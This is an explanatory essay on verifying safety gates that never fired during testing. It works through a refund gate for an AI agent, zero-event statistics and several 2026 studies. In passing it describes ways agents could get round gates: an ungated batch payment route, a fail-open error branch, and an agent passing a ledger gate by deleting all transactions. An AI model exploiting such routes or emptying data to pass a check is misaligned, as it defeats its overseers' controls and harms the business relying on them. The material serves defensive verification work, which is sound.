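# Can a safety check that never fired in testing be verified by reading its code?

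## What does it mean for a safety check to go untested?

A safety check is code that examines an action or an output and can refuse it. Payment systems run such checks before moving money, and software teams run them before a release. Developers now also use them with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database or a payment service. Before deploying such a system, developers normally run a validation suite, a set of test cases that represent the conditions it will meet. Some checks may refuse nothing during the whole suite because no test case contains what they guard against. The developers then have to decide how to describe those checks in the validation report.

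A check *fires* when it returns a refusal, so a check that runs and allows the action has not fired. Its *trigger condition* is the real situation in which it should fire. This differs from the comparison in the code. For example, the code may compare a stored number with a limit, while the trigger condition is that someone is actually about to pay out too much.

A *gate* is a check whose refusal stops the action or the release. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates pre-action denial, which keeps an action from executing, from post-action denial, which lets it execute and withholds the result. For a payment or any other irreversible step, only pre-action denial enforces anything. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reserves "gate" for deterministic program logic, such as a pattern match or a compiler, and calls a check that consults a language model a "judge". Under the definition above,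 a model can also be a gate if its refusal stops the action or the release.

Checks that never fire turn up in deployed systems. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, screened 13 automated checks around an agent that builds interactive artifacts on request. Three of them never fired on any build in the sample, which had 350 builds for the checks that read source code and 550 for those that load the finished product. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a gate that did fire in testing. The gate checks programs that generate the geometry of a structural part, and it rejected all 18 of the cases it was supposed to reject in a 32-case suite, including a part with one hole shifted by a millimetre and another with a stiffener deleted. The study's author also reviewed the gate's code, which added to the evidence from these rejections. Verification is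 harder when code review is the only evidence.

### The refund gate

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, and the shop's policy is that no refund above 500 dollars goes out without approval. A gate sits between the agent and the payment service:

```python
def refund_gate(request):
    try:
        amount = ledger.lookup(request.order_id)
    except Exception:
        return ALLOW
    if amount > 500 and not request.approved:
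        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

The gate looks up the amount in the shop's ledger. If the lookup raises an error, the gate returns ALLOW. If the amount is above 500 dollars and the request has no approval, it returns BLOCK. Otherwise, it returns ALLOW.

For validation the developers wrote 200 scenarios, and the largest refund in them was 180 dollars. The gate ran 200 times and never blocked.

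### Four histories behind "no problems"

A validation report on this run would list "no problems" for the gate. Any of four situations could have led to that entry: the check didn't run, it ran but no trigger condition occurred, a trigger condition occurred but the check didn't fire, or the check fired but the firing is missing from the record.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that reported PASS for about two weeks without anybody noticing that some of its checks had not run. A database that its test cases read had not been initialised, so every case that touched it raised an error and was recorded as "unavailable". One part of the gate had run neither of its two checks, and another had run six of its eight. The gate counted violations only among the cases that had produced a result and passed if it found none, so it would pass even if no case had produced a result.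 The only outward sign was that the run finished in 48 seconds, which looked healthy.

Missing runs also need not be random, and can be concentrated on broken builds. In Xu's system, the test harness skipped a check whenever it classified a build as unsafe to probe, and the pipeline recorded each skip as a pass. Over four runs, which may share some builds, the harness skipped its probes on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Similarly, *IACDM* (2026), which tests a method for AI-assisted programming, reports that a hook meant to log test outcomes failed to register in 4 of 12 projects. An auditor who read only the exit criteria would have concluded that the hook had worked in all 12.

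The refund gate is a case where the check ran and no trigger condition occurred. The gate correctly allowed all 200 refunds, but a reader can tell this only from the refund amounts in the scenarios, not from the gate's output. The output would also be 200 ALLOWs if forty of the refunds had been for 900 dollars and the gate had missed them all. How much such a run shows statistically is a separate question, but it is at least evidence that the gate does not block small refunds.

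The dangerous case is a check that did not fire even though its trigger condition was present, and the 2026 studies contain several. One of Xu's never-fired checks is meant to detect blank output. Human reviewers found 90 blank screenshots among 239, and the check fired on none of the 90. It reports a blank frame only if every point in a sparse grid has nearly the same colour, which turned out to be a poor stand-in for what a person means by blank. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of gates for post-quantum cryptography, the researchers had written down in advance that they would abandon the study if the gate's verdict ever differed from the recorded truth. It did differ, but their program computed the stop rule from a list of disagreements and never added one kind of verdict to that list. The program therefore printed that the rule "did not fire" and went on to the timing measurements.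 The researchers noticed, followed the written rule instead of the code, and discarded the run.

A check can also fire correctly on one trigger condition and miss a closely related one. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) tested a gate that compares a published inventory of satellite catalogues with what a program actually fetched. The gate fired on the original defect, a catalogue that the program had never fetched. It missed a second error, which had survived the first correction, because it covered only the four main catalogues. Afoud and Wu point out that a deterministic gate passes any error that its test does not express. In one of their runs, every step of a four-step question returned a non-empty answer of the right type that appeared in a retrieved text, so every step check passed, but the chain of answers led to James Cook instead of the correct answer, Sebastian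 Cabot.

A check can also fire without appearing in the results. In the experiment behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate stood between coding agents and a mock service. When the gate blocked a request, the agent received an error and the request never reached the service. The study read its outcomes from the service's log, so blocked requests were missing from them. The gate kept its own log, but the scoring code did not count the blocks recorded there, so the scores gave no sign that the gate had fired. The author had to count the blocks separately from the run records.

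Xu proposes recording one of three values for each check: fired, ran without firing, or did not run. Jeon's similar repair added "unable to determine" to pass and violation and made that value fail the build, which then failed on the same six-of-eight it had been passing. The third value helps only if somebody counts it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that treating an unevaluated action as compliant inflates every estimate of reliability. Leaving such cases out is no better. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of the checks that decide when an agent's work is done, 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test items were recorded as "not judged" and excluded from the denominator, and the success rate on the rest looked perfect.

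Even a careful three-valued record uses "ran without firing" both when the refund gate correctly did not fire and for the blank-output check's 90 misses. Telling these apart requires knowing from another source whether the trigger condition was present.

### Passing on nothing

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, uses *vacuous pass* to mean a pass from a check that examined nothing relevant. Hill had built a verifier that recomputes an evidence bundle's headline numbers from the files inside it. An outside auditor, Giulio D'Erme, declared 9,999 verdicts in a bundle whose evidence held 3, then replaced the evidence file with the four bytes `null` and updated the file's hash to match. The verifier had no verdicts to recompute from, so it found no mismatch and accepted the bundle. Hill concludes that "nothing bad was found" is meaningful only once somebody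 has separately established that the detector can fire.

*Bounded Loops* gives the clearest example. An agent had to repair accounts that did not reconcile, and the gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so the easiest way to pass was to delete every transaction. The study counts 47 gate defects in its own catalogue of such tasks and attributes all of them to this mechanism.

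A check can pass vacuously in more than one of the four histories. Jeon's release gate passed vacuously because its component checks had not run. The ledger gate did run, but an agent could have destroyed the books it checked, and destroyed books satisfied its conditions.

### What a working check needs

For a check to prevent the harm it exists to prevent, six things have to hold together.

1. Every route to the action calls the check.
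2. The inputs that the check reads are true.
3. The test inside the check covers every hazardous state.
4. The refusal branch runs as written.
5. The rest of the system obeys the refusal, and the refusal leaves the system safe.
6. The build and settings in use are the ones that somebody examined.

Ferrando (2026) proves a small theorem from similar assumptions in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. Let *u* be the sequence of effects an agent has completed, *x* the pending effect, and *L* the set of safe sequences, which includes the empty one. Ferrando assumes that every effect passes through a decision point; that a mandatory gate rejects *x* whenever *ux* is outside *L*; that decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate judges *x* against the true *u*; and that a rejection or a failure of the gate blocks the effect. It follows by induction that every completed sequence is safe. The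 agent starts with the empty sequence, which is in *L*. A blocked request leaves *u* unchanged, and a released one extends it to *ux*, which is in *L* because the gate would otherwise have rejected *x*.

The theorem's guarantee depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Ferrando acknowledges that these break if a call bypasses the wrapper, an event never reaches the monitor, a summary of the event omits the fact that mattered, or an intervention fails. They also break if a check fails open, meaning that it allows the action when the check itself breaks, whereas a check that fails closed refuses it. The theorem also assumes that the monitoring code and the delivery of events are correct, which includes much of what conditions 2 and 4 require.

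Condition 6 tends to be left out entirely. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, assumes a correct compiler and a reliable execution environment and leaves configuration files out of scope. That boundary is reasonable for a document about source code, but a gate can depend on a setting as much as on a line of code.

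### The inference in dispute

The product verification chapter of NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook lists four ways to show that a product meets its requirements, and each has a counterpart for the refund gate. A *test* uses the product and collects detailed data, for example by submitting an unapproved refund of 600 dollars and recording what the gate, the agent and the payment service do. A *demonstration* shows that the product meets the requirement without detailed measurements, as when a developer shows an auditor the gate blocking one large refund. *Inspection* is visual examination, such as opening the file and confirming that the limit is 500. *Analysis* predicts behaviour from models and calculation, and is the closest match for working out on paper what the gate would return for 600 dollars.

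A developer who calls a check "verified" without having run its refusal branch has some basis for using the word. Black and colleagues count code review and static analysis (examination of the code without running it) as verification. NASA's guidance for software lists analysis, review and inspection beside testing, and SEBoK's *System Verification*, from the systems engineers' shared reference work, accepts evidence from inspection, analysis and calculation. But accepting these methods does not mean accepting any one of them as sufficient on its own. Black and colleagues recommend, at minimum, both static analysis and running the program. According to the NASA handbook, engineers generally turn to analysis when no prototype or finished product is available, but anyone who can send a refund gate a made-up request can test it directly.

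Following the routes that execution can take through a check and its callers, by eye or with a tool, is *code-path analysis*. Crediting a check as correct on the strength of that analysis, without having seen it fire, is *structural verification*. (Hill's tool prints "structural verification: PASS" in another sense: it means that a bundle's format, hashes and recomputed numbers passed the tool's own checks.) The reasoning behind the credit runs: **"the branch was never taken, but its code is correct, so the check is verified."**

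For the refund gate, the first clause describes what happened in 200 scenarios. The second depends on someone having read the code that compares the refund with 500 dollars, checks for approval and returns BLOCK. The conclusion goes further than either clause, because a verified gate should stop an unapproved 600-dollar refund when an agent tries to issue one, and that requires all six conditions to hold.

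## What does a check's silence during validation show?

The refund gate never fired during a run of 200 small refunds. This suggests that unapproved refunds above 500 dollars are probably not very common and that the gate rarely blocks a small refund. The run gives no information about whether the gate would block a large one, so it adds no support to a developer's conclusion, from reading the code, that the gate works.

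### How common the trigger condition could be

Clinical researchers face a similar problem when a small trial ends without a single case of the side effect they were looking for. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with such a result. Suppose each of *n* independent patients has the same probability π of the side effect. The chance that none of them has it is (1 − π)^*n*. Setting that chance equal to α, the error the researchers will accept, and solving for π gives the upper limit:

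π = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For the refund gate, the event is an unapproved refund above 500 dollars, *n* is 200, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. If such refunds made up more than 1.5% of requests, a random set of 200 would have more than a 95% chance of containing at least one. The rule of three, a shortcut that estimates the limit as 3/*n*, also gives 1.5%, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

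At a rate of 1.5%, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month could receive 150 over-limit requests. To lower the upper bound on that rate to one in 1,000, the developers would need 2,995 scenarios without a single over-limit refund.

The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent, which they often won't be. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains the correction epidemiologists use when they sample animals in herds. Animals from the same herd resemble each other, so each extra animal adds less information than one from another herd. The correction divides the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of animals per herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the developers wrote 20 basic scenarios and made ten variants of each. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, the 200 scenarios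 count as about 71 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4.1%. If all ten variants of a scenario share the same refund amount, ρ is 1 for this purpose, the 200 scenarios count as 20, and the limit is about 14%.

A bigger problem is that developers usually write scenarios by hand instead of drawing them at random from real requests. If they didn't think to include a large refund, the zero reflects their choice of scenarios, and the 1.5% limit does not apply to real customers' requests to the shop. Two hundred requests drawn at random from last year's records would support the limit much better.

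### When the gate's output is the only evidence

In the calculation above, the developers knew the refund amounts, so they could count the trigger conditions without relying on the gate. Suppose they had instead replayed 200 real requests and kept only the gate's answers. The 200 ALLOWs would depend on two unknowns: the rate *p* at which over-limit refunds occur, and the gate's *sensitivity* *S*, the share of true trigger conditions on which it fires.

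Veterinary authorities meet this problem when they certify that a region is free of a cattle disease, because their tests miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the probability that a survey of *n* animals finds at least one case as 1 − (1 − *pS*)^*n*. An all-negative survey therefore limits only the product *pS*. For 200 ALLOWs, the product is at most about 1.5%, and what that implies for *p* depends on the sensitivity one assumes:

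| Assumed sensitivity of the gate | Highest rate of over-limit refunds compatible with 200 ALLOWs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 14.9% |
| 1% | no limit |

The gate's silence shows that over-limit refunds are rare only if the gate works, which is the point in dispute. Veterinary surveys face a similar problem because they must take their figure for test sensitivity from another source. Meletis and colleagues warn that this figure is sometimes an expert's best guess, and that survey results can't show that the guess is wrong, because a missed infection is always compatible with a sensitivity below 100%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

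### Why silence does not favour a working gate

An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds.

A gate that blocks every over-limit refund and a broken one that never blocks anything are both certain to return 200 ALLOWs for 200 refunds of 180 dollars or less, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer who thought before the run that the gate was 90% likely to work should still think so afterwards, and two million more small refunds would not change that.

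The algebra of diagnostic tests supports the same conclusion. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance of a positive result as *pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*). Here *p* is the share of cases in which the trigger condition is present, *S* is the sensitivity, the share of those cases that the test catches, and *C* is the specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. When no trigger condition is present, *p* is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − *C*, the rate of false alarms, which does not depend on *S*.

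The run did test whether the gate wrongly blocks refunds. A gate that blocked every refund would have failed immediately, and 200 correct ALLOWs put the same 1.5% limit on the rate of false blocks for refunds like these. Meletis and colleagues make the equivalent point that surveys of disease-free regions can provide information about, at most, a test's specificity. The refund gate's sensitivity could still be anything from 0 to 1, and only cases that meet the trigger condition can narrow that range.

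If the trigger condition may have been present, silence is evidence that the gate is broken. A broken gate always stays silent, while a perfect one stays silent with probability (1 − *p*)^200, where *p* is the share of real requests that are over-limit. If *p* is 1%, that probability is about 13%, so a silent replay is about 7.5 times as likely with a broken gate as with a perfect one. Silence is never more likely with a working gate than with a broken one, whatever the value of *p*.

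Even a long service record can leave the likelihood ratio at 1. Suppose the gate runs for a year without blocking anything, and the shop's accounts show that no improper refund went out. If the accounts are complete, nobody requested an improper refund, since the gate would have either blocked it or let it through. The record doesn't show that the gate is useless either, because a good check against a rare event rarely blocks anything.

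### Xu's thirteen checks

The developers of the artifact-building agent that Xu studied wanted to know which of its automated checks they could turn into gates. Xu therefore compared how often each of the 13 checks fired on broken and acceptable builds. A build counted as broken if a vision-model judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. It counted as acceptable if the judge passed it, the user published it and nobody complained. The sample had 550 builds for the runtime checks, which load the finished product in a browser, and 350 for the static checks, which read its source code.

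Of the 13 checks, only two clearly distinguished broken builds from acceptable ones after a statistical correction for testing them all at once. The better one, which looks for script errors, fired on 63 of 235 broken builds and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, a difference of 22 percentage points. Two more checks gave weak results that were not significant after the correction. The other nine showed no detectable difference. Three of them fired on nearly everything, including one that flagged 174 of 175 broken builds and all 175 acceptable ones. Another three fired on a minority of both groups at similar rates, and the last three never fired.

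One of the silent checks, document-language, ran on all 350 static builds. Xu had no independent labels for the fault this check looks for, so, as with the refund gate, its silence could mean either that the fault never occurred or that the check misses it.

Independent evidence was available for the other two silent checks, which look for blank output. Separate confirmation had identified 14 blank builds in the sample of 550, or 2.5%, but neither check fired. A developer who assumed that the checks worked would have calculated from their silence that at most about 0.5% of builds were blank.

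The blank-output check missed all 90 screenshots that humans had labelled blank. Unlike the refund scenarios, each of these cases gave the check an opportunity to fire, so they give a direct estimate of its sensitivity. The zero-event formula, now with *n* = 90 and firing as the event, puts the 95% upper limit on sensitivity at 3.3%. A detector that caught only 5% of blank builds would have had about a 1% chance of missing all 90.

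Xu acknowledges that the human labels have no stated labelling procedure, reviewer count or measure of agreement between reviewers. Even if a third of the 90 labels were wrong, zero firings on the remaining 60 would still limit the check's sensitivity to about 4.9%.

Changing the detector's threshold would not have fixed it. Blank builds were darker on average than acceptable ones, but they overlapped so much that the best single brightness cutoff would catch 84% of the blank builds and also flag 66% of the acceptable ones. The detector needs to measure something else. Confirming that its code compares the sampled points correctly would not have revealed this.

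### Skipped checks and the 84% ceiling

Checks in Xu's records were sometimes silent because the harness had skipped them on builds it treated as unsafe to probe. On 40 of the 550 builds in the sample, 39 of them broken, the only runtime check it ran was the script-error check. In each of the four runs, it skipped the other runtime checks on about 16% of the broken builds.

If the harness skips a share *s* of broken builds, a check's sensitivity in operation is (1 − *s*) times its sensitivity on the builds where it runs. With *s* at about 16%, even a perfect check can catch no more than about 84% of broken builds, and one that catches 90% of the broken builds it runs on catches about 76% overall. Improving the check's code does not raise this limit, because the harness controls which builds the check runs on. The limit does not apply to the script-error check, which monitors the page as it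 loads instead of probing it afterwards. That check was also the only runtime check that clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones.

These percentages come from convenience samples that Xu took from one deployment over a short period, and other systems will have different numbers. The judge that helped to label builds as broken is part of the same system, and some users may not have complained about faults. Retries can also produce several builds from one request, so the clustering problem applies here too. The finding about blank output is more reliable than the rest because it is based on people looking at screenshots rather than on the judge.

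### How Jeon's release gate passed

The release gate that Jeon describes also reported PASS without running all its checks. The gate was for a system that detects specified conditions in stored sensor readings. One part of the gate failed to run two checks, both meant to confirm that a detector stays silent when it should.

Two rules decided the result. A simplified version of the first, in Python, looks like this:

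```python
finished = [c for c in cases if c.result is not None]
violations = [c for c in finished if c.result == "violation"]
passed = len(violations) == 0
```

If no case produces a result, `finished` and `violations` are both empty, and zero violations counts as a pass. The second rule checked whether all the finished cases were consistent, and it failed the build only if the value was False. With no finished cases, the value was a placeholder meaning "no answer", which is not equal to False, so the build passed.

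The surrounding steps hid the problem further. The pipeline waited for only one of its two databases to be ready. A set-up step turned the resulting error into a warning and carried on. The pipeline then accurately recorded an empty result for each affected case. No step compared the number of cases that had finished with the number that should have.

Jeon's repair added that comparison. The gate now calculates the expected number from the case definitions, so the number rises automatically when someone adds a case. An "unable to determine" result fails the build only in the release pipeline, so developers can still run the gate offline on their own machines. Jeon wrote eleven tests for the new decision rule and also ran them against the old code. Six failed there, all because the old code let an empty set pass. The repaired gate rejected the build, which passed again only after the team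 fixed the missing data and the counts reached eight of eight and seven of seven.

The repaired gate confirms that the detectors ran, but it still doesn't establish that they work. Separate work on the same system found one detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped firing, the repaired gate would still have passed the build.

Jeon later found the same empty-set fault in one of his own tools, which scans files for identifying names before they enter the repository. He had read its code several times while editing it but noticed the fault only when he ran the tool. Reading had not revealed the fault because it was a missing comparison rather than an incorrect line. This is a single author's account of an anonymised system, and outsiders can check its figures only against a snapshot that he prepared. He also did not examine every rule in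 the gate, so he established the fault only in the two rules that decided this run.

### Recording three values

The three-valued record Xu proposes has a precedent in medical statistics, where tests can be inconclusive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a six-cell table that counts positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for patients with and without the disease. Missing results go into another table, also divided by whether patients have the disease.

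The division by true status is what exposes a pattern like the one in Xu's harness. His counts for two runtime checks come out as follows:

| Check | Builds | Fired | Ran without firing | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script error | 235 broken | 63 | 172 | 0 |
| Script error | 315 acceptable | 15 | 300 | 0 |
| Blank output | 235 broken | 0 | 196 | 39 |
| Blank output | 315 acceptable | 0 | 314 | 1 |

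"Broken" here covers many faults besides blank output, so not all 196 are misses. But the 39 skipped builds are now visible, whereas the original record showed them as passes.

Someone also has to decide how to count the cases that did not run. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Xu applies the first half of this rule to broken builds by counting every skip as a failure to fire, which produces the 84% ceiling.

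In the same table for the refund gate, the row for refunds within the limit would have 200 under "ran without firing", and the row for unapproved refunds above 500 dollars would have three zeros. Readers of the validation report could then see that the developers had never tested the case the gate is meant to stop.

A check can run without evaluating its condition, though. The refund gate returns ALLOW when its ledger lookup fails, so with the test ledger offline it would have run 200 times without comparing any amount with the limit. Jeon therefore asks for a reason beside every count of zero refusals: the program evaluated the condition and no input met it, no input could meet it, or the program never evaluated it. He made this mistake himself with four checks that run in order. The last three showed zero refusals, and he concluded that the rejected records would have passed them. The first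 check had rejected all of those records, so the later checks never ran on them.

Rejections need a reason in the record too. In Xu's deployment, 32.5% of the vision judge's rejections listed no issue. Someone reviewing those rejections could not tell from the record whether the judge had responded to a real fault.

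## What can reading the code path establish?

After the 200 small refunds, the refund gate's sensitivity could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Reading the code can narrow that range, because a reader can work out what the gate would do with a 600-dollar refund.

Reading also has an advantage over testing, because an analysis can cover every input at once while a test covers only one. Thomas (2024), in *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives the example of 1/a-b, presumably meaning 1 divided by *a* − *b*, which fails whenever *a* equals *b*. Tests that execute every path through the program could still miss this fault if none of them uses equal values. Static analysis, Thomas argues, can find the possible division by zero almost instantly or show that there isn't one. If *a* and *b* are 32-bit integers, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs,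 and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 585 years. A reader who sees that an earlier line stops the program whenever *a* equals *b* can rule out the fault from that line alone.

The same argument applies to the refund gate. Testing it with an unapproved refund of 600 dollars shows that it blocks that amount, while reading the line `if amount > 500 and not request.approved` shows that it blocks every unapproved refund over 500 dollars, as long as the lookup returns the right number. For a short check without loops, a careful reading can cover more inputs than any test suite.

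### Following the code path

The reader needs more than the gate's own code, because what matters is whether the payment goes out. Suppose the shop's program contacts the payment service in two places, one for single refunds and one for refunding many orders at once, for example after a cancelled delivery run:

```python
def issue_refund(request):
    if refund_gate(request) == BLOCK:
        return "refused"
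    payments.send(request)

def issue_batch(requests):
    for request in requests:
        payments.send(request)
```

The reader starts by drawing a *control-flow graph*. Each node is a group of statements that run one after another, and each arrow is a possible jump between groups. According to *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, following data through such graphs is the predominant technique in the field. Inside the refund gate, the graph has four routes. Each has a *path condition*, the set of facts that must hold for execution to take it:

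| Route | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup error | The ledger lookup raises an error | ALLOW |
| Small refund | The lookup works and the amount is at most 500 | ALLOW |
| Approved refund | The lookup works, the amount is above 500 and the request has approval | ALLOW |
| Refusal | The lookup works, the amount is above 500 and the request has no approval | BLOCK |

All 200 validation scenarios took the small-refund route.

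The reader then checks whether the gate *dominates* the payment, meaning that every route from the start of the program to the payment passes through the gate. In `issue_refund`, the call to the gate dominates the call to `payments.send`. But `issue_batch` never calls the gate, so an agent can get an unapproved 900-dollar refund paid by submitting it in a batch.

The search for this defect has to start from the action and find everything that can call `payments.send`. Someone who starts from the gate and looks up its callers will find `issue_refund`, see that it handles the gate's answer correctly, and have no reason to open `issue_batch`, which never mentions the gate. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a study of broken access control in web applications, describes the claim that a check is missing as a claim about the whole application rather than about a line. The applications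 in the study had a median of 220 routes (addresses at which an application accepts requests), and the largest had 999.

The reader also confirms that some input can satisfy the refusal branch's path condition. Here, an amount of 600 without approval does. If an earlier line had capped `amount` at 500, the branch would look correct but could never run.

Next, the reader traces each input to its source. The amount comes from the ledger, and the approval comes from a field of the request, so the reader has to find what sets that field. *Beyond Sensitive APIs* (2026) uses a language model to look for access-control flaws in Android firmware. It has the model check whether the protections on a path constrain the same operation and data as the sensitive step, and whether an attacker could control or forge the authority behind those protections. If the agent could set `approved` itself, the gate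 would be useless. Here we assume that only the shop's approval service can set it.

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows why the question about operation and data needs care. A function returns the edit history of a wiki page. Line 3 works out which document the page refers to, lines 74 and 75 refuse users who lack permission to see that document's history, and line 106 fetches the history. A reader has to confirm that line 106 still uses the document checked on line 74, after 30 lines of other code.

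The caller must also use the gate's return value. `issue_refund` compares it with BLOCK and stops if they match. If `issue_refund` called `refund_gate(request)` but ignored the result, the gate would still dominate the payment but would not prevent it.

Finally, the reader lists the exception paths. The gate fails open on any error from the ledger lookup, so a ledger timeout during an unapproved 900-dollar refund lets the refund through. The broad `except Exception` also hides programming mistakes. If someone renamed `ledger.lookup` without updating the gate, every lookup would raise an error and the gate would allow every refund. But the gate wouldn't catch an error in the comparison with 500, so that error would stop `issue_refund` before the payment.

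Reading the code therefore revealed two defects that the validation run did not: the error branch that fails open and the batch route that never calls the gate. Testing one unapproved 600-dollar refund through `issue_refund` while the ledger was working would have made the gate fire without exposing either defect. Both are simple to fix. The error branch should return BLOCK when the lookup fails, and both routes should have to send payments through a single function that contains the gate.

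### What symbolic execution adds

*Symbolic execution* tools can do some of this work. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, these tools run a program on symbols instead of particular values. They collect the path condition of each route and pass it to a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy it or determines that none exist. For the refusal branch, the solver might return an amount of 501 and no approval, the test case that the validation suite lacked.

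A developer can also use the tool to check whether any route ends in ALLOW when the order is above 500 dollars and nobody has approved it. The tool would find the lookup-error route if its model of the ledger includes failed lookups. If every lookup in the model returns a number, the tool will find no such route and the gate will look sound.

External calls like this one are a known weakness of the technique, as are complicated data structures. Wang, Liu and colleagues chose Python for their study partly because it has no widely adopted symbolic execution tool. PyExSMT cannot handle external function calls, classes or exceptions. CrossHair needs an explicit type for every argument and treats types it can't handle as integers or strings. The refund gate's error branch involves an external call and an exception, so PyExSMT could not have analysed that branch.

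Code can also have too many routes to check one by one. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row produce more than a million routes, and a loop can produce an unlimited number.

### What no analyser can decide

Thomas is right about many particular programs, but no analyser can give a correct yes or no for every program. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, set out the standard proof. Suppose a function `halts(P, I)` always determined correctly whether program P stops on input I. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P, loops forever if `halts(P, P)` returns true, and otherwise stops. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and stops if `halts` returns false. The answer is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write `halts`.

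The same limit applies to division by zero. We can replace any program's divisions with equivalent code that cannot fail, then insert a division by zero just before each point where the program finishes. The new program divides by zero exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect detector of division by zero would also solve the halting problem. Replacing the inserted division with an unapproved payment shows that nobody can build a perfect detector of payments that bypass a gate either.

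An analyser can still check the refund gate fully, because the gate has four routes and no loops. The limit matters for the whole application around it, where an analyser must sometimes return "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues count 37 rules that no tool can check perfectly among the 158 in MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules for critical software. They warn that several tools report only yes or no, and that some of these give no warning about code that may break a rule, which makes them unsuitable for safety work. A clean report from such a tool could mean that it ruled out the fault or that it couldn't determine whether the fault was there.

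### What the reader has to assume

Even a perfect reading of the refund gate would not settle all six conditions of a working check:

| Condition | What reading can settle | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Every route calls the gate | Whether each route in the code calls it | No other program can send payments |
| The inputs are true | Where each input comes from | The ledger's figures are right |
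| The test covers every hazardous state | Which states the test refuses | No other state is hazardous |
| The refusal branch runs as written | Whether the branch is reachable and what it returns | The interpreter and libraries work as documented |
| The system obeys the refusal and stays safe | Whether the caller stops the payment | Stopping the payment leaves the system safe |
| The running build and settings are the ones examined | Only what the examined files contain | The shop is running those files with those settings |

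Reading the code can establish the most about the refusal branch, and it can also establish much about the routes and the caller. Whether the inputs are true, whether the check tests for the right condition, and which build is running depend on facts outside the code. For example, Xu's blank-output check failed because of a wrong assumption about hazardous states, not because of an error in its code.

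### How reliable human readers are

The table describes a reader who makes no mistakes, but real readers make them. In a study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labeled routes through 120 programs from coding contests. For each route, they decided whether any input could lead the program down it and whether it would divide by zero. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Given how the labels were distributed, that corresponds to disagreement on roughly 7% of the routes. The programs had no outside dependencies, and the readers knew which fault to look for.

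People agree less when the question is looser. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to judge 60 comments from an automated code reviewer, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Both studies measure agreement rather than accuracy, and two readers can make the same mistake. Still, the results suggest that a second reader is worth having, particularly one who works through the routes independently before seeing the first reader's notes.

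### How much static analysers miss

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six static analysers on 27 C programs containing 192 known vulnerabilities. Individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a detection, but raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. Earlier evaluations often reported detection rates of around 80%, using artificial bugs that researchers inserted into programs.

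Static analysers miss some defects because they have no rule for them, which is a particular problem for gates. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) describes two earlier investigations, of 19 and 20 missed defects, in which almost all the defects either had no rule aimed at them or were specific to the application. For example, no general-purpose analyser comes with a rule for a shop's 500-dollar limit, because that limit is specific to the application.

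More recent tools have not clearly solved the problem. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested versions of the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed snapshots of C and C++ projects. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool raised any relevant alert in the files that the security fix had changed. They also measured how well the number of alerts separated vulnerable code from fixed code, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every tool scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Newer versions of CodeQL flagged more vulnerable code, but also more fixed code, at almost the same rate.

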